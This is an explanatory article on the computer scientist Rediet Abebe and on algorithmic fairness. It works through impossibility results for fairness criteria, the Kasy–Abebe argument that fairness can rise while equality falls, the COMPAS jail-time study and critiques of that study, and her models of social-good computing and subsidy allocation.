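# Rediet Abebe on fairness, inequality and who sets the agenda of AI research

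## Who is Rediet Abebe, and what does it mean to call an algorithm fair?

Rediet Abebe (born 1991) is an Ethiopian computer scientist who studies how algorithms and inequality affect each other. An algorithm here means any fixed procedure that turns information about people into a score or a decision, such as who gets a loan, which student goes to which university, or which defendant waits for trial in jail. Abebe has argued, mostly in co-authored papers and sometimes in talks and interviews, that the common tests of whether such a procedure is fair require too little. She also argues that computing can support social change but not replace it, and that the people whom AI affects should help choose the problems AI researchers work on.

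### From Addis Ababa to Tübingen

Abebe grew up in Addis Ababa. At the end of twelfth grade, Ethiopian students took a national exam and listed their preferences, and a central process then assigned each of them a university and a major. It tended to place high scorers in medicine. Abebe wanted to study mathematics, and she recalled in Quanta Magazine's *A Computer Scientist Who Tackles Inequality Through Algorithms* that at about 12 she was already panicking that she would have to become a doctor. She avoided this by studying abroad, starting at Harvard in 2009.

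At home, Abebe had put people's unmet needs down to scarcity. The public schools in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where she attended Harvard, challenged that assumption. The city had plenty of money, yet many of its Black, Latino, low-income, immigrant and disabled pupils were two to four grades behind their classmates. Abebe went to school board meetings to find out why, and for some time she thought of this as a hobby alongside mathematics. During a year of advanced mathematics at the University of Cambridge in England, she decided to switch to computer science, a field she describes as outward-looking, where she could pursue both interests.

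After that, she earned a doctorate at Cornell with the thesis *Designing Algorithms for Social Good* (2019). Her adviser was Jon Kleinberg, according to Facebook Research's *Rediet Abebe*. Kleinberg also co-wrote one of the impossibility results explained below. She then held a junior fellowship at Harvard and a post at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2022 she won an Andrew Carnegie Fellowship for a project on statistical software used as courtroom evidence.

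The staff list in Tübingen AI Center's *Our team consists of 25 research groups with more than 300 scientists* lists Abebe as a professor at the University of Tübingen, in Germany, and at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, an AI research institute, where she leads a group called "AI & Mechanisms". The university had listed her for a full professorship in machine learning and intelligent systems by April 2025, but many out-of-date profiles still place her at Berkeley. Her recent work in Tübingen includes *Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026), which presents a mathematical model of a loop between people and platforms. A platform's predictions shift what people think, people influence one another, and the platform then trains on the resulting opinions.

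Abebe has also helped found three organisations. Mechanism Design for Social Good (MD4SG) began in 2016 as a small online reading group that she led with Kira Goldner. Mechanism design is the design of rules for allocating things when people may be strategic about what they report. For instance, a family may not list its favourite school first if failing to get in would hurt its chances at other schools. Economists and computer scientists had already used such methods to match kidney donors with patients and pupils with schools, and the reading group wanted to know where else they might help. By 2020, as Abebe told Omaar in *5 Q’s for Rediet Abebe, Co-founder of Mechanism Design for Social Good*, MD4SG had working groups on subjects including housing, discrimination and the climate, and active participants from over 100 institutions.

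Abebe founded Black in AI in 2017 with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. It started as a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and became a nonprofit. Satyanarayana's *Timnit Gebru* (2026) describes its aim as increasing the presence, inclusion, visibility and health of Black people in the field. Its work includes helping Black students apply to graduate school, through a programme that Abebe co-led when Carnegie Corporation of New York published *Rediet Abebe*. The newest of the three is the conference on Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms, and Optimization (EAAMO), which first met in 2021. It brings researchers together with practitioners who deal with problems such as homelessness and unequal access to health care. Simons Foundation's *Rediet Abebe* lists her as a co-founder of the conference and a programme co-chair of its first meeting.

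### Two fairness criteria in one example

Much of the argument about fair algorithms grew out of the risk scores that judges across the United States use to help decide whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail before trial. One tool, COMPAS, uses more than 100 factors to give each defendant a score from 1 to 10 (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*).

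A made-up tool with round numbers is easier to follow. Take two groups of 100 defendants. In the first group 50 people will go on to reoffend, and in the second 20 will. (These shares are the groups' base rates.) The tool sorts people into flagged and not flagged, with these results:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Do not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Flagged | 50 | 20 |
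| Flagged, and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, and do not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 80% | 80% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 20% | 5% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 20% | 20% |

Somebody has to decide what this tool is for before anyone can ask whether it is fair. An algorithm's objective function is the quantity it is built to maximize or minimize. If the designer chose the number of correct calls, the tool scores 172 out of 200. It flags 14 people who would not reoffend and misses 14 who would, and this objective counts all 28 mistakes as equally bad. The data cannot settle how to weight the two kinds of mistake. A designer who thinks it much worse to jail a harmless person than to release a dangerous one would weight the first kind more heavily and end up with a tool that flags fewer people.

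A fairness criterion is usually an additional constraint that the algorithm must satisfy while pursuing its objective. Abebe explained the general method to Quanta Magazine using the example of a government office that hands out income subsidies on a fixed budget. The researcher states an objective and the constraints, which may include fairness, then designs an algorithm and proves how close it comes to the best possible result. In the courtroom case, the fairness constraint is statistical and compares groups such as races or sexes.

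One candidate is predictive parity, which requires that, among people who receive a given decision, the average of the predicted quantity is the same in every group. Here the decision is a flag and the predicted quantity is reoffending. The tool passes because 80% of flagged people in each group reoffend, so a judge can interpret a flag the same way whichever group the defendant belongs to.

Error-rate balance instead requires the tool to flag the same share of people in every group, among those with the same true outcome. The tool does this for people who would reoffend, missing 20% of them in each group, but not for people who wouldn't. It flags 20% of those people in the first group and 5% in the second.

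Both conditions sound like something a fair tool should meet. In the dispute over COMPAS, each side relied on a different one and had correct figures to support it. According to *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021), COMPAS scores matched the actual probability of reoffending whatever the defendant's skin colour, but Black defendants were far more likely than white ones to get a high score and then not reoffend.

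### Why both criteria cannot hold

Suppose the designer tries to fix the tool by equalising the error rates, letting it flag 16 of the 80 harmless people in the second group instead of 4. Non-reoffenders in both groups now have a 20% risk of being flagged. But the tool no longer has predictive parity, because only 16 of the 32 people flagged in the second group reoffend. A flag there is right half the time, compared with 80% in the first group. The tool is also less accurate, getting 160 people right instead of 172. All 12 new mistakes are flags on harmless members of the second group, and nobody in the first group is better off.

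No cleverer adjustment gets round this. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that such criteria cannot all hold at once when reoffending rates differ between groups. The reason is a piece of counting. Write *p* for a group's base rate, *t* for the share of its reoffenders whom the tool flags, and *v* for the share of flagged people who reoffend. Then:

share of non-reoffenders flagged = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

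Correct flags number *t* × *p* for each person in the group, and for every correct flag there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the number of non-reoffenders, 1 − *p* for each person in the group, gives the formula. In the example, *v* and *t* are both 80% in both groups, so only the first factor differs. It is 1 in the first group and ¼ in the second, which gives wrong-flag rates of 20% and 5%. Predictive parity requires *v* to be the same in both groups, and error-rate balance for reoffenders requires the same of *t*. If *p* differs, the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged must differ too, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or never catches anyone.

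Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a parallel result for tools that give a probability rather than a yes or no. Their counterpart to predictive parity is calibration, which means that in each group, about 70% of the people who get a score of 0.7 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. Their counterpart to error-rate balance is that the average score of reoffenders should be the same in every group, as should the average score of non-reoffenders.

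The same two groups illustrate the proof. If scores are calibrated, they must add up to the number of people who reoffend, 50 in the first group and 20 in the second. Balance means that the average score of reoffenders, *a*, is the same in both groups, as is the average score of non-reoffenders, *b*. The first group then requires 50*a* + 50*b* = 50, and the second requires 20*a* + 80*b* = 20. The only solution is *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Every reoffender must get a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0, so the tool must predict perfectly. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and the conflict would disappear.

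So whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, as in practically every real case, someone has to choose between definitions of fairness. Abebe took part in a 2019 workshop on the subject. Its report, *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), published by the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), an American research-planning body, points out that the theorems apply to human decisions as well as algorithmic ones, so a judge who uses no software and is sometimes wrong faces the same trade-off.

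The base rates may also be unreliable. "Reoffends" in a court's data normally means that the police arrested the person again, and the same report calls future arrest a poor and possibly biased stand-in for committing a crime. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, part of the gap between 50 and 20 may come from the patrols. A tool can satisfy predictive parity perfectly on such data and still reproduce the bias in its predictions.

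### The dispute over what the criteria are for

By the late 2010s researchers had many definitions of fairness. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues counted at least six kinds in this one application, some of them incompatible with one another. Some researchers treated the problem as a choice among criteria, to be made separately for courts, lending, hiring and other uses. Others asked whether such criteria deal with injustice at all.

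Some of the doubters used statistical methods themselves. Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that imposing group criteria on pretrial decisions could greatly reduce public safety. A natural alternative is to estimate each person's risk as well as possible and apply one cut-off to everyone. This holds each individual to the same standard but generally violates the group criteria. Group criteria can also hurt the people they are meant to protect, as the 12 extra wrongful flags above suggest.

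Others thought this work started too late, after the problem had already been defined. CCC reported a worry throughout the 2019 discussions that researchers were defining their problems too narrowly. Choosing fairly among applicants does nothing for people too disadvantaged to apply. Predicting who will miss a court date leads to the question of whom to jail, whereas finding out why people miss court dates might lead to removing the obstacles. A fairness criterion can be used to compare the prediction tool's mistakes across groups, but not to judge whether jail and release should be the only options. The report also counts who decides how algorithms are designed and deployed as a fairness concern in its own right, one that error rates don't measure.

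A decent defense of algorithms is that the alternative is usually a person with biases of their own. The workshop report cites a case in which résumé-screening software reduced discrimination against unconventional candidates, and a simulation in which risk scores combined with human judgment narrowed racial disparities compared with judges alone. These are good reasons to compare a tool with what it replaces, but they don't address the complaint about which options are considered in the first place. That is the complaint Abebe takes furthest, in two joint papers, one with the economist Maximilian Kasy on what fairness criteria leave out and another on four roles that computing can play in social change.

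Most researchers who debate these questions belong to the AI ethics community, which focuses on present harms and injustice. The AI safety community overlaps with it and is concerned with accidents, misuse and loss of control, including catastrophic risks. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Research Groups* lists an AI safety group alongside Abebe's.

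## Why does Abebe think fairness criteria are too narrow?

In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Abebe and Kasy, who teaches at Oxford, argue that a change to an algorithm can make it fairer by the usual criteria while making people more unequal (Kasy and Abebe, 2020). They presented the paper in 2021 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Kasy has since taken the argument further, without Abebe, in a review article and a book.

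### Why a profit-maximizing employer can be fair by definition

The model has a decision-maker, such as an employer, a court or a university, who says yes or no to one person after another. It uses four quantities:

- *W* is the decision: 1 if the employer hires the applicant and 0 if not.
- *M* is merit, meaning whatever the decision-maker cares about. For an employer this is what the worker would add to revenue. For a court it is reoffending, so the word implies no moral praise.
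- *c* is the cost of a yes, here the wage.
- *Y* is the outcome that matters to the affected person, such as income or days in jail.

The employer tries to maximize profit, which is the average of *W* × (*M* − *c*). Merit is hard to see in advance, so the employer predicts it from the application and hires everyone whose predicted *M* is above *c*, without taking *Y* into account.

Now suppose that *M* is always 0 or 1, the wage is between the two, and the employer predicts *M* perfectly. The employer then hires exactly the people with *M* = 1. Average merit among the new employees is 1 in every group, so predictive parity holds. Error-rate balance also holds, because there are no errors. If 90% of one group and 10% of another have *M* = 1, the employer hires those same percentages and still satisfies both criteria.

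An employer can fail the test only through prejudice that costs money, a bad measure of merit, or imperfect prediction. A perfectly informed employer who sought only profit would therefore pass. Kasy and Abebe think the criterion has little critical force because it leaves out whether profit ought to decide who gets a job.

Real employers and courts predict badly, of course, and the impossibility results apply precisely because they do. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, tried to close this gap with a theorem: the closer a decision-maker comes to the profit of someone who never makes a mistake, the less error rates can differ between groups. The guarantee is loose, though. Take the made-up courtroom tool from the previous section, which gets 14% of 200 people wrong, and assume that both kinds of mistake cost the same. Harmless members of the first group make up 25%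 of all defendants, and harmless members of the second make up 40%. Kasy's formula limits the difference in wrong-flag rates to 0.14 × (1/0.25 + 1/0.4), or 91 percentage points. The actual difference is 15. If the tool got only 1% of people wrong, the limit would be a more useful 6.5 points. COMPAS is nowhere near that, since more than a third of the defendants who scored above 4 did not reoffend within two years. So "profit maximization implies fairness" is true near perfection and says little about the tools that courts actually use. (*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes the dependence explicit, deriving a total "unfairness budget" from a model's prediction error and the differences between groups.)

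### Three ways to become fairer and less equal

Kasy and Abebe raise three objections to fairness criteria. For each, they give a small example in which predictive parity improves while inequality gets worse.

One complaint is that the criteria legitimise inequality whenever merit accounts for it. In a numerical version of the paper's algebraic example, an employer can see only which group each applicant belongs to. Half of one group and 70% of the other are productive. A productive worker is worth 1 to the employer, an unproductive worker is worth 0, and the wage is 0.4. The average member of either group is worth more than the wage, so the employer hires everybody. This violates predictive parity, because average merit is 0.5 among employees from one group and 0.7 among those from the other. The employer then buys software that identifies productive workers perfectly, and keeps only them.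 Predictive parity now holds, but if the groups are the same size, 40% of people have lost their jobs.

The test is the same whatever causes the differences in merit. Kasy imagines a company that promotes whoever its software predicts will add most to profit. The company passes over Lakisha because the software predicts she is more likely to have children, and Jamal because it predicts he is more likely to have elderly relatives to look after. An economist examines the system and finds no discrimination, since it maximizes profit as intended.

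Some newer evidence suggests that more accurate rankings can widen gaps between groups. In *The Accuracy Trap*, Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026) studied agencies that rank people by risk and can help only a few of them. Noise in the ranking raises the lower-scoring group's chance of selection, and precision reduces it. Their simulation uses two equally large groups whose average risk is 0.8 and 0.3, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. If the agency can help 5% of people, their model implies that a ranking with a correlation of only 0.2 with true risk selects members of the higher-risk group about 1.2 times as often as the others. A perfect ranking selects them about 2.9 times as often. The pattern also appeared when the researchers added noise to risk scores for 583 families in Toronto's child welfare system and for American breast cancer patients. Whether the wider gap is bad depends on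 what the agency provides. In the cancer data, Black patients had higher predicted mortality (42% against 33% for white patients), so a more precise ranking would give them more of the scarce care.

Kasy and Abebe also object that the criteria cover only what happens inside the algorithm. Their hiring example has four equally common types of worker: productive and unproductive members of an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. Advantaged people start with an outcome of 1 and disadvantaged people with 0, and a job adds 1 to anyone's outcome. At first, the government pays employers a subsidy of 1 for each disadvantaged person they hire, so employers hire everyone except unproductive members of the advantaged group. When the government abolishes the subsidy, employers hire only productive workers.

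| Type of worker | Outcome with subsidy | Outcome without subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, productive | 2 | 2 |
| Advantaged, unproductive | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, productive | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, unproductive | 1 | 0 |

While the subsidy lasts, average merit among employees is 1 in the advantaged group and 0.5 in the disadvantaged group, which violates predictive parity. Abolishing it brings both averages to 1, but the variance of outcomes (the average squared distance from the mean) rises from 3/16 to 1/2. The only people affected are unproductive members of the disadvantaged group, whose outcomes fall from 1 to 0, below everyone else's. The gap between the two groups' average outcomes doubles from 0.5 to 1. Nobody in the example pays for the subsidy, so it can't show whether the policy is worth its cost. But it does show that a change can increase fairness while reducing equality,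 which is all Kasy and Abebe need it to establish.

The remaining complaint is that the criteria compare groups and ignore inequality within them. Suppose merit in one group is 0, 1, 2 or 3, all equally common, and in a second group is 1 or 2, also equally common. With a wage of 0.7, the employer hires everyone whose merit is at least 1, so average merit is 2 among employees from the first group and 1.5 among those from the second. A new law then requires predictive parity, and the employer complies by turning away members of the second group whose merit is 1. Both averages are now 2, as the law requires, but no one has gained. If a person's outcome is their merit, plus 1 if they have a job, the worse-off half of the second group drops from 2 to 1 while the better-off half stays at 3. Overall variance rises from about 1.2 to 1.6. The same could happen in lending. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026)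 describes how a lender can achieve almost perfect parity between groups while making loans to the same wealthy people in each.

These complaints don't apply equally to every criterion. Demographic parity, which requires the employer to hire the same share of each group, does not depend on merit. Kasy places it between the merit-based criteria and equality of welfare. But an employer can satisfy it while leaving great inequality within each group and without compensating for the groups' different starting positions.

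### Measuring effects, and asking who chooses the objective

Kasy and Abebe propose two other ways to judge an algorithm. One is to estimate its causal effect on inequality across the whole population, including people it never processes. An auditor must first choose an outcome, a measure of inequality or welfare, and a population, all of which are moral choices. For each kind of person, the auditor then estimates how much a yes rather than a no would change the measure, and multiplies that by how much the new algorithm changes that person's chance of a yes. The average of these products, multiplied by the share of the population that the algorithm covers, approximates the effect.

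Choosing the measure also means choosing welfare weights, which set how much a small gain to one person counts compared with the same gain to another. If the measure is average income, everyone has the same weight. If the measure is the average of the square root of income, a small gain to someone with an income of 1 counts twice as much as the same gain to someone with an income of 4.

Researchers had already brought welfare into the field by then. In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) built a welfare measure into the training of algorithms and found that requiring a minimum level of welfare often limited inequality between individuals. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021) built on Kasy and Abebe in *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality*, making the reduction of a disparity the algorithm's objective. In one example, a hiring committee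 chooses which career fairs to attend to correct a gender imbalance among applicants. That works for a committee that already wants to correct the imbalance, but most of Kasy and Abebe's paper is about decision-makers with other goals.

They therefore also propose asking who gets to choose the objective function, and who owns the data and algorithms. To measure power, they take a policy's decisions as given and work out which welfare weights would make those decisions optimal. An optimal policy treats someone when the person's weight multiplied by their gain exceeds the cost. Suppose treatment costs 1, and a policy treats someone who would gain 2 but not someone who would gain 4. This is optimal only if the person treated has a weight above 1/2 and the person left out has a weight below 1/4. In effect, the policy counts a unit of benefit to the person treated more than twice as much as a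 unit to the person left out.

This is a good way to expose a policy's priorities, but calling the result power seems a stretch. An official who simply misjudged who would benefit could produce the same weights without favouring anyone. A profit-maximizing employer who hires the most productive applicants gives them high implied weights, though they may have no say in anything the company does. Kasy and Abebe present the weights as only one possible notion of power. To find out who has power, one would still have to look at who set the objective and who could change it. Kasy has since argued along these lines in *The Means of Prediction* (2025), which holds that when AI does harm, it is usually by succeeding at an objective that suits the people who control it, and that the remedy is democratic control of those objectives.

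### The COMPAS study

Kasy and Abebe also tried their approach on real data, the COMPAS scores behind the earlier dispute. The decision *W* is a risk score above 4, merit *M* is reoffending within two years, and the outcome *Y* is time in jail. They compared three scenarios. The "affirmative action" scenario lowers every Black defendant's score by one point and raises every white defendant's by one. The status quo uses the actual scores. Perfect prediction gives a score of 10 to everyone who reoffended and 1 to everyone who didn't. They then estimated how much jail time each set of scores would produce. For this they used a causal forest, a machine learning method that estimates how an effect varies with people's characteristics, in this case race, sex, age, criminal record and the seriousness of the charge.

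| | Affirmative action | Status quo | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants scoring above 4 | 49% | 59% | 52% |
| White defendants scoring above 4 | 47% | 35% | 40% |
| Reoffending among Black high scorers | 67% | 64% | 100% |
| Reoffending among white high scorers | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| Mean jail time, Black defendants (days) | 49.1 | 53.0 | 65.9 |
| Mean jail time, white defendants (days) | 36.9 | 29.5 | 42.9 |
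| Racial gap in mean jail time (days) | 12.2 | 23.5 | 23.0 |
| Interquartile range of jail time (days) | 23.8 | 25.0 | 59.9 |

Predictive parity improves from left to right, as the difference in reoffending rates between Black and white high scorers shrinks from 12 percentage points to 4 and then to zero. Meanwhile, the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of defendants, grows from 23.8 days to 59.9.

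Kasy and Abebe conclude that inequality rises at each step, both between and within racial groups, but their figures only partly support this. The racial gap nearly doubles when the affirmative action adjustment is removed, but it does not grow between the status quo and perfect prediction. In relative terms it shrinks over that step, from 80% more jail time for Black defendants to 54% more. The interquartile range covers all defendants together, so it can't separate inequality within each race from inequality between races.

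Another problem with the perfect-prediction scenario is that it makes the scores accurate but also moves them all to the ends of the scale. Average jail time rises from 44 days to 57 even though slightly fewer people score above 4. Some of the extra spread may therefore come from the extreme scores rather than from better prediction.

The jail-time estimates also assume no hidden confounding, meaning that nothing missing from the data affects both a defendant's score and their time in jail. This is hard to believe, since poverty, for instance, might raise the score and separately make it harder to pay bail. Abebe and Kasy (2021), in *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*, the slides for the paper, called the assumption "Not credible, but useful for illustration." The study is also rather narrow by the paper's own standard, since it counts defendants' days in jail but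 not harm to victims of crime or to defendants' families. It is best read as a demonstration of the method. The hiring examples make the logical point more clearly, without needing the data.

### Objections from several directions

Some people will side with the fair policy in the hiring examples. In Stone Center's *Thomas Mulligan Transcript* (2026), the philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues that people deserve jobs and income on the basis of merit, and that a society which distributes them this way is just. But Kasy and Abebe's *M* is a poor measure of what people deserve, because it is whatever the decision-maker wants, which in Lakisha's case included not having children. Mulligan's argument supports a hiring algorithm only where the employer wants the qualities for which people deserve reward. Researchers also disagree about which inequalities are fair. Kasy (2024) points out in *Fair inequality*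 that researchers studying discrimination treat the predictable part of a gap as fair and the unexplained rest as unfair, while those studying equality of opportunity do the opposite.

One can also hold that treating people alike regardless of race is a duty in itself, whatever its effect on the distribution of income or jail time. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) consider this position defensible as long as its supporters acknowledge its downsides. They also note that explicit use of race often triggers heightened legal scrutiny in the United States, a standard that is very hard to meet. A court system that adjusted scores by race, as in the affirmative action scenario, would probably be sued.

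Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, like Kasy and Abebe, mostly judge algorithms by their consequences, but their main example supports the opposite conclusion about prediction. Screening for diabetes is worthwhile for patients whose risk exceeds about 1.5%. A model that ignores race underestimates the risk of Asian patients, and nearly 14% of them would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from. About 9% of white patients would get a screening that does them more harm than good. Equalising error rates causes similar problems. With a single 1.5% threshold, the model misses 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and under 0.1% of Asian patients with the disease. To make both rates 0.7%, a clinic would have to screen white patients above 0.9% risk and Asian patients only above 2.5%, which is worse for people in both groups.

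In this case better prediction helps everybody, whereas in Kasy and Abebe's first example it put 40% of people out of work. The results differ because the objectives serve different interests. A clinic that screens people who will benefit is pursuing the patient's own good, so *M* and *Y* are more or less the same, and patients aren't competing for a fixed number of screenings. An employer's profit, by contrast, is separate from an applicant's income. Kasy and Abebe's criticism is strongest when the decision-maker's objective differs from the interests of the people affected, and it gives little reason to distrust accuracy when the two match.

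People who agree to judge a policy by its consequences may still disagree about how much each consequence matters. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 Americans how an imaginary city should hand out free rides to court when Black residents live farther away and their rides cost more. Giving Black residents 30% of the rides would keep 730 people out of jail, the most possible, and giving them half would keep out 710. Only 19% of respondents chose the plan that kept the most people out of jail. The even split was the most popular, and many wanted to give Black residents more than half.

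Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, goes further than Kasy and Abebe in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), an essay that appeared in a 2026 collection. Narayanan, who became disillusioned while co-writing a textbook on fairness in machine learning, argues that fairness belongs to a whole institution, including its staff, rules and appeals, and that it makes little sense to ask whether the algorithm alone is fair. Even if journalists had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, it would still be debatable whether a state may jail people for crimes they haven't committed yet. Kasy and Abebe's COMPAS study doesn't address that question, because all three of its scenarios use a risk score to influence time in jail.

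Narayanan's other example is hiring software. One video-interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score when testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Such a tool might treat every race and sex equally and still demean applicants, who have to perform for a machine that may not measure anything relevant to the job. If the software is a patch on a broken hiring process, making it fair is, in Narayanan's phrase, "a bandage for a bandage". Narayanan still credits the fairness movement with some results, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased résumé screener.

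Part of the essay also poses a problem for Kasy and Abebe. Their audit begins with someone choosing an outcome, a measure of welfare and a population. Narayanan, drawing on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, argues that officials generally can't state their values in advance like this, and discover them by choosing between concrete policies. He also thinks democratic politics, not scholars, should decide how much disparity an institution should have to correct. Kasy and Abebe could accept much of this, since they also want to know who chooses the objective. But it means that replacing a fairness criterion with a welfare measure doesn't settle the hardest choice.

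## How does Abebe think computing can help against inequality?

"AI for social good" is a label for projects that apply AI to problems such as poverty, health or education. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2019) describes a typical one, which predicted which children in Chicago were at risk of lead poisoning so that inspectors could remove the hazard before the children were poisoned. Abebe uses the phrase for her own work, including in the title of her thesis and the name of MD4SG, but she criticizes how researchers often do such work. In a lecture at Columbia reported by Bwog, a student news site, she described three pitfalls: assuming that the right algorithm will fix a social problem, adjusting existing institutions when researchers could question them, and treating symptoms in a way that distracts from the cause.

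### Starting from the problem

Abebe said in a 2022 episode of How to Fix the Internet, a podcast from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, that a machine learning researcher who gets new data tends to ask "what can I predict here?" If the data cover household finances, the researcher may choose to predict poverty as the US government officially measures it. But the economist Mollie Orshansky proposed that measure in the 1960s as something of a placeholder and warned against applying it generally. The government still uses it, almost unchanged except for inflation, so a model could predict official poverty very well and still miss many people who can't pay their rent.

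Her other example came from a survey of machine learning in education. Abebe's team showed a paper on predicting student dropout to someone who worked at a large state university, and he asked what he was supposed to do with the prediction. Telling students they are likely to drop out doesn't help them much. He suggested predicting which students were about to miss another class, because staff could contact those students and ask what would help them attend. Abebe told EFF that if researchers had started by talking to educators, they could have learned which problem to work on.

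The official's version, a model of absences, would probably overlook students who attend every class and leave because they run out of money. But a prediction that nobody can act on doesn't help those students either.

### Four roles for computing

In *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), Abebe, Barocas and colleagues ask whether computing can support fundamental reform as well as small improvements to existing systems. They accept the criticism that much technical work takes an unjust status quo for granted. They propose four modest roles for computing (diagnostic, formalizer, rebuttal and synecdoche) and describe the risks of each.

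Researchers can use computing as a diagnostic, to measure a problem without claiming to solve it. Abebe worked with Microsoft on a study of health searches across Africa, which sorted questions about HIV by topic and assessed the pages that came up. Searches about drugs and breastfeeding often led to good information, but those about symptoms and natural cures often led to bad information. One reason, according to Bwog, was that medical websites had about five times as many pages on drugs as on natural cures. Someone who asks whether garlic cures AIDS may get bad information because reliable sites haven't covered the question well.

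One risk of measuring a problem is that people start trying to improve the measurement instead of fixing the problem. American regulators treat it as strong evidence of discrimination if an employer selects one protected group at less than 80% of the rate of another. Some employers now make sure they reach 80% and pay less attention to other kinds of bias. A diagnosis may also lead to no change. Mass incarceration continues even though researchers have measured it in great detail.

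Computing acts as a formalizer when it forces people to spell out a vague goal. Courts are supposed to detain defendants who might flee or seriously hurt someone, but many risk tools predict whether a defendant will miss a court date, which can happen because the bus didn't come. Once a designer writes down what the tool predicts, others can see the mismatch and object. But the designer may pick whatever goal the available data can measure, and an institution may end up scoring individuals when it should be evaluating its own policies.

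Rebuttal means using technical expertise to show what computing can't do. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement wanted software for its "Extreme Vetting" programme to judge whether a visa applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society". A group of computing scholars replied in a letter that no computational method could measure this reliably, and the agency later abandoned the plan. Abebe told Omaar that the letter led to that decision, but the joint paper says only that the decision came later. The impossibility theorems about fairness are also rebuttals, since they apply to every possible risk score.

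But complaints that a tool doesn't work may lead its makers to fix it. After an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial facial analysis performed worse on women and people with darker skin, Microsoft and IBM reported that they had improved their systems. That is a good result for anyone who wanted equal accuracy, but a more accurate system may be worse for opponents of police surveillance.

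Abebe and colleagues think computing can draw attention to inequality by serving as a synecdoche, a part that stands for the whole. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* is about poverty, but it approaches the subject through three automated systems used to decide who gets welfare in Indiana, rank homeless people in Los Angeles, and predict child abuse and neglect in a Pennsylvania county. Abebe and colleagues think the book got more attention because of this focus on technology. The risk is that software becomes a scapegoat, and people who are angry about an algorithm that rations housing may do nothing about the housing shortage.

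### Which household should get the money?

*Subsidy Allocations in the Presence of Income Shocks* (Abebe, Kleinberg and Weinberg, 2020) is the most developed example of formalizing. An income shock is a sudden loss or expense, such as a missed paycheck or a medical bill. Most American assistance programmes base eligibility on income, but two families with the same income may face very different shocks.

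In the model, a household has a yearly surplus *c*, which is its income minus its regular expenses. Shocks arrive at random, *β* of them a year on average, and cost *μ* each on average. "Ruin" means that the household's savings fall below zero at any point in the future. If it starts with no savings, and its surplus exceeds the average yearly cost of its shocks, then:

chance of ruin = *βμ*/*c*

This example uses two made-up households. The last row of the table is also based on the assumption that shocks follow an exponential distribution, with small ones common and large ones rare.

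| | Household A | Household B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly surplus before shocks | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Average number of shocks a year | 1 | 10 |
| Average cost of a shock | $500 | $300 |
| Chance of ruin without help | 50% | 75% |
| Chance of ruin with an extra $500 every year | 33% | 67% |
| Chance of ruin with a single payment of $500 | 30% | 49% |

Suppose the planner can give one household an extra $500 a year. To protect the household in most danger, the planner gives the money to B. To have as few ruined households as possible, the planner gives it to A, whose risk falls by 17 percentage points compared with 8 for B. In general, the first aim requires ranking households by *βμ*/*c*. The second requires ranking them by how fast that fraction falls as income rises, which is *βμ*/*c*², multiplied by a weight if ruin would be worse for some households than for others.

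Both planners could truthfully say they were helping the neediest. Abebe and colleagues prove that these two rankings can be exact opposites, and that either can also be the opposite of a ranking by income. Choosing the wrong ranking can cause a loss that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of households.

The form of the subsidy matters too. A planner who wants to minimize the number of ruined households should give a single payment of $500 to B, whose risk falls by 26 points, compared with 20 for A. B is at risk because one of its frequent shocks may arrive before it has saved anything. Its first shock comes after about five weeks on average, when a subsidy of $500 a year would have paid out only about $50. A's first shock comes after a year on average, when A would have received the full $500. Real programmes differ in the same way. Food assistance lowers a family's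 monthly expenses, while proposed "baby bonds" would give people wealth.

The model assumes that income is steady apart from the shocks, so it handles a permanent job loss badly. It also assumes that households don't change their spending when they get help. Savings are hard to define too, because a family that can borrow from relatives has a reserve that doesn't appear on a bank statement. A later model, in *Allocating Stimulus Checks in Times of Crisis* (2021), includes the financial ties through which one person's shock can affect others.

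An agency would also need data on shocks. Abebe told Omaar about a separate study in which the shocks people experienced during a year predicted poverty as accurately as the government's annual income measures. That could let an agency step in before an eviction instead of waiting for the year's income figures.

### When is individual prediction worth it?

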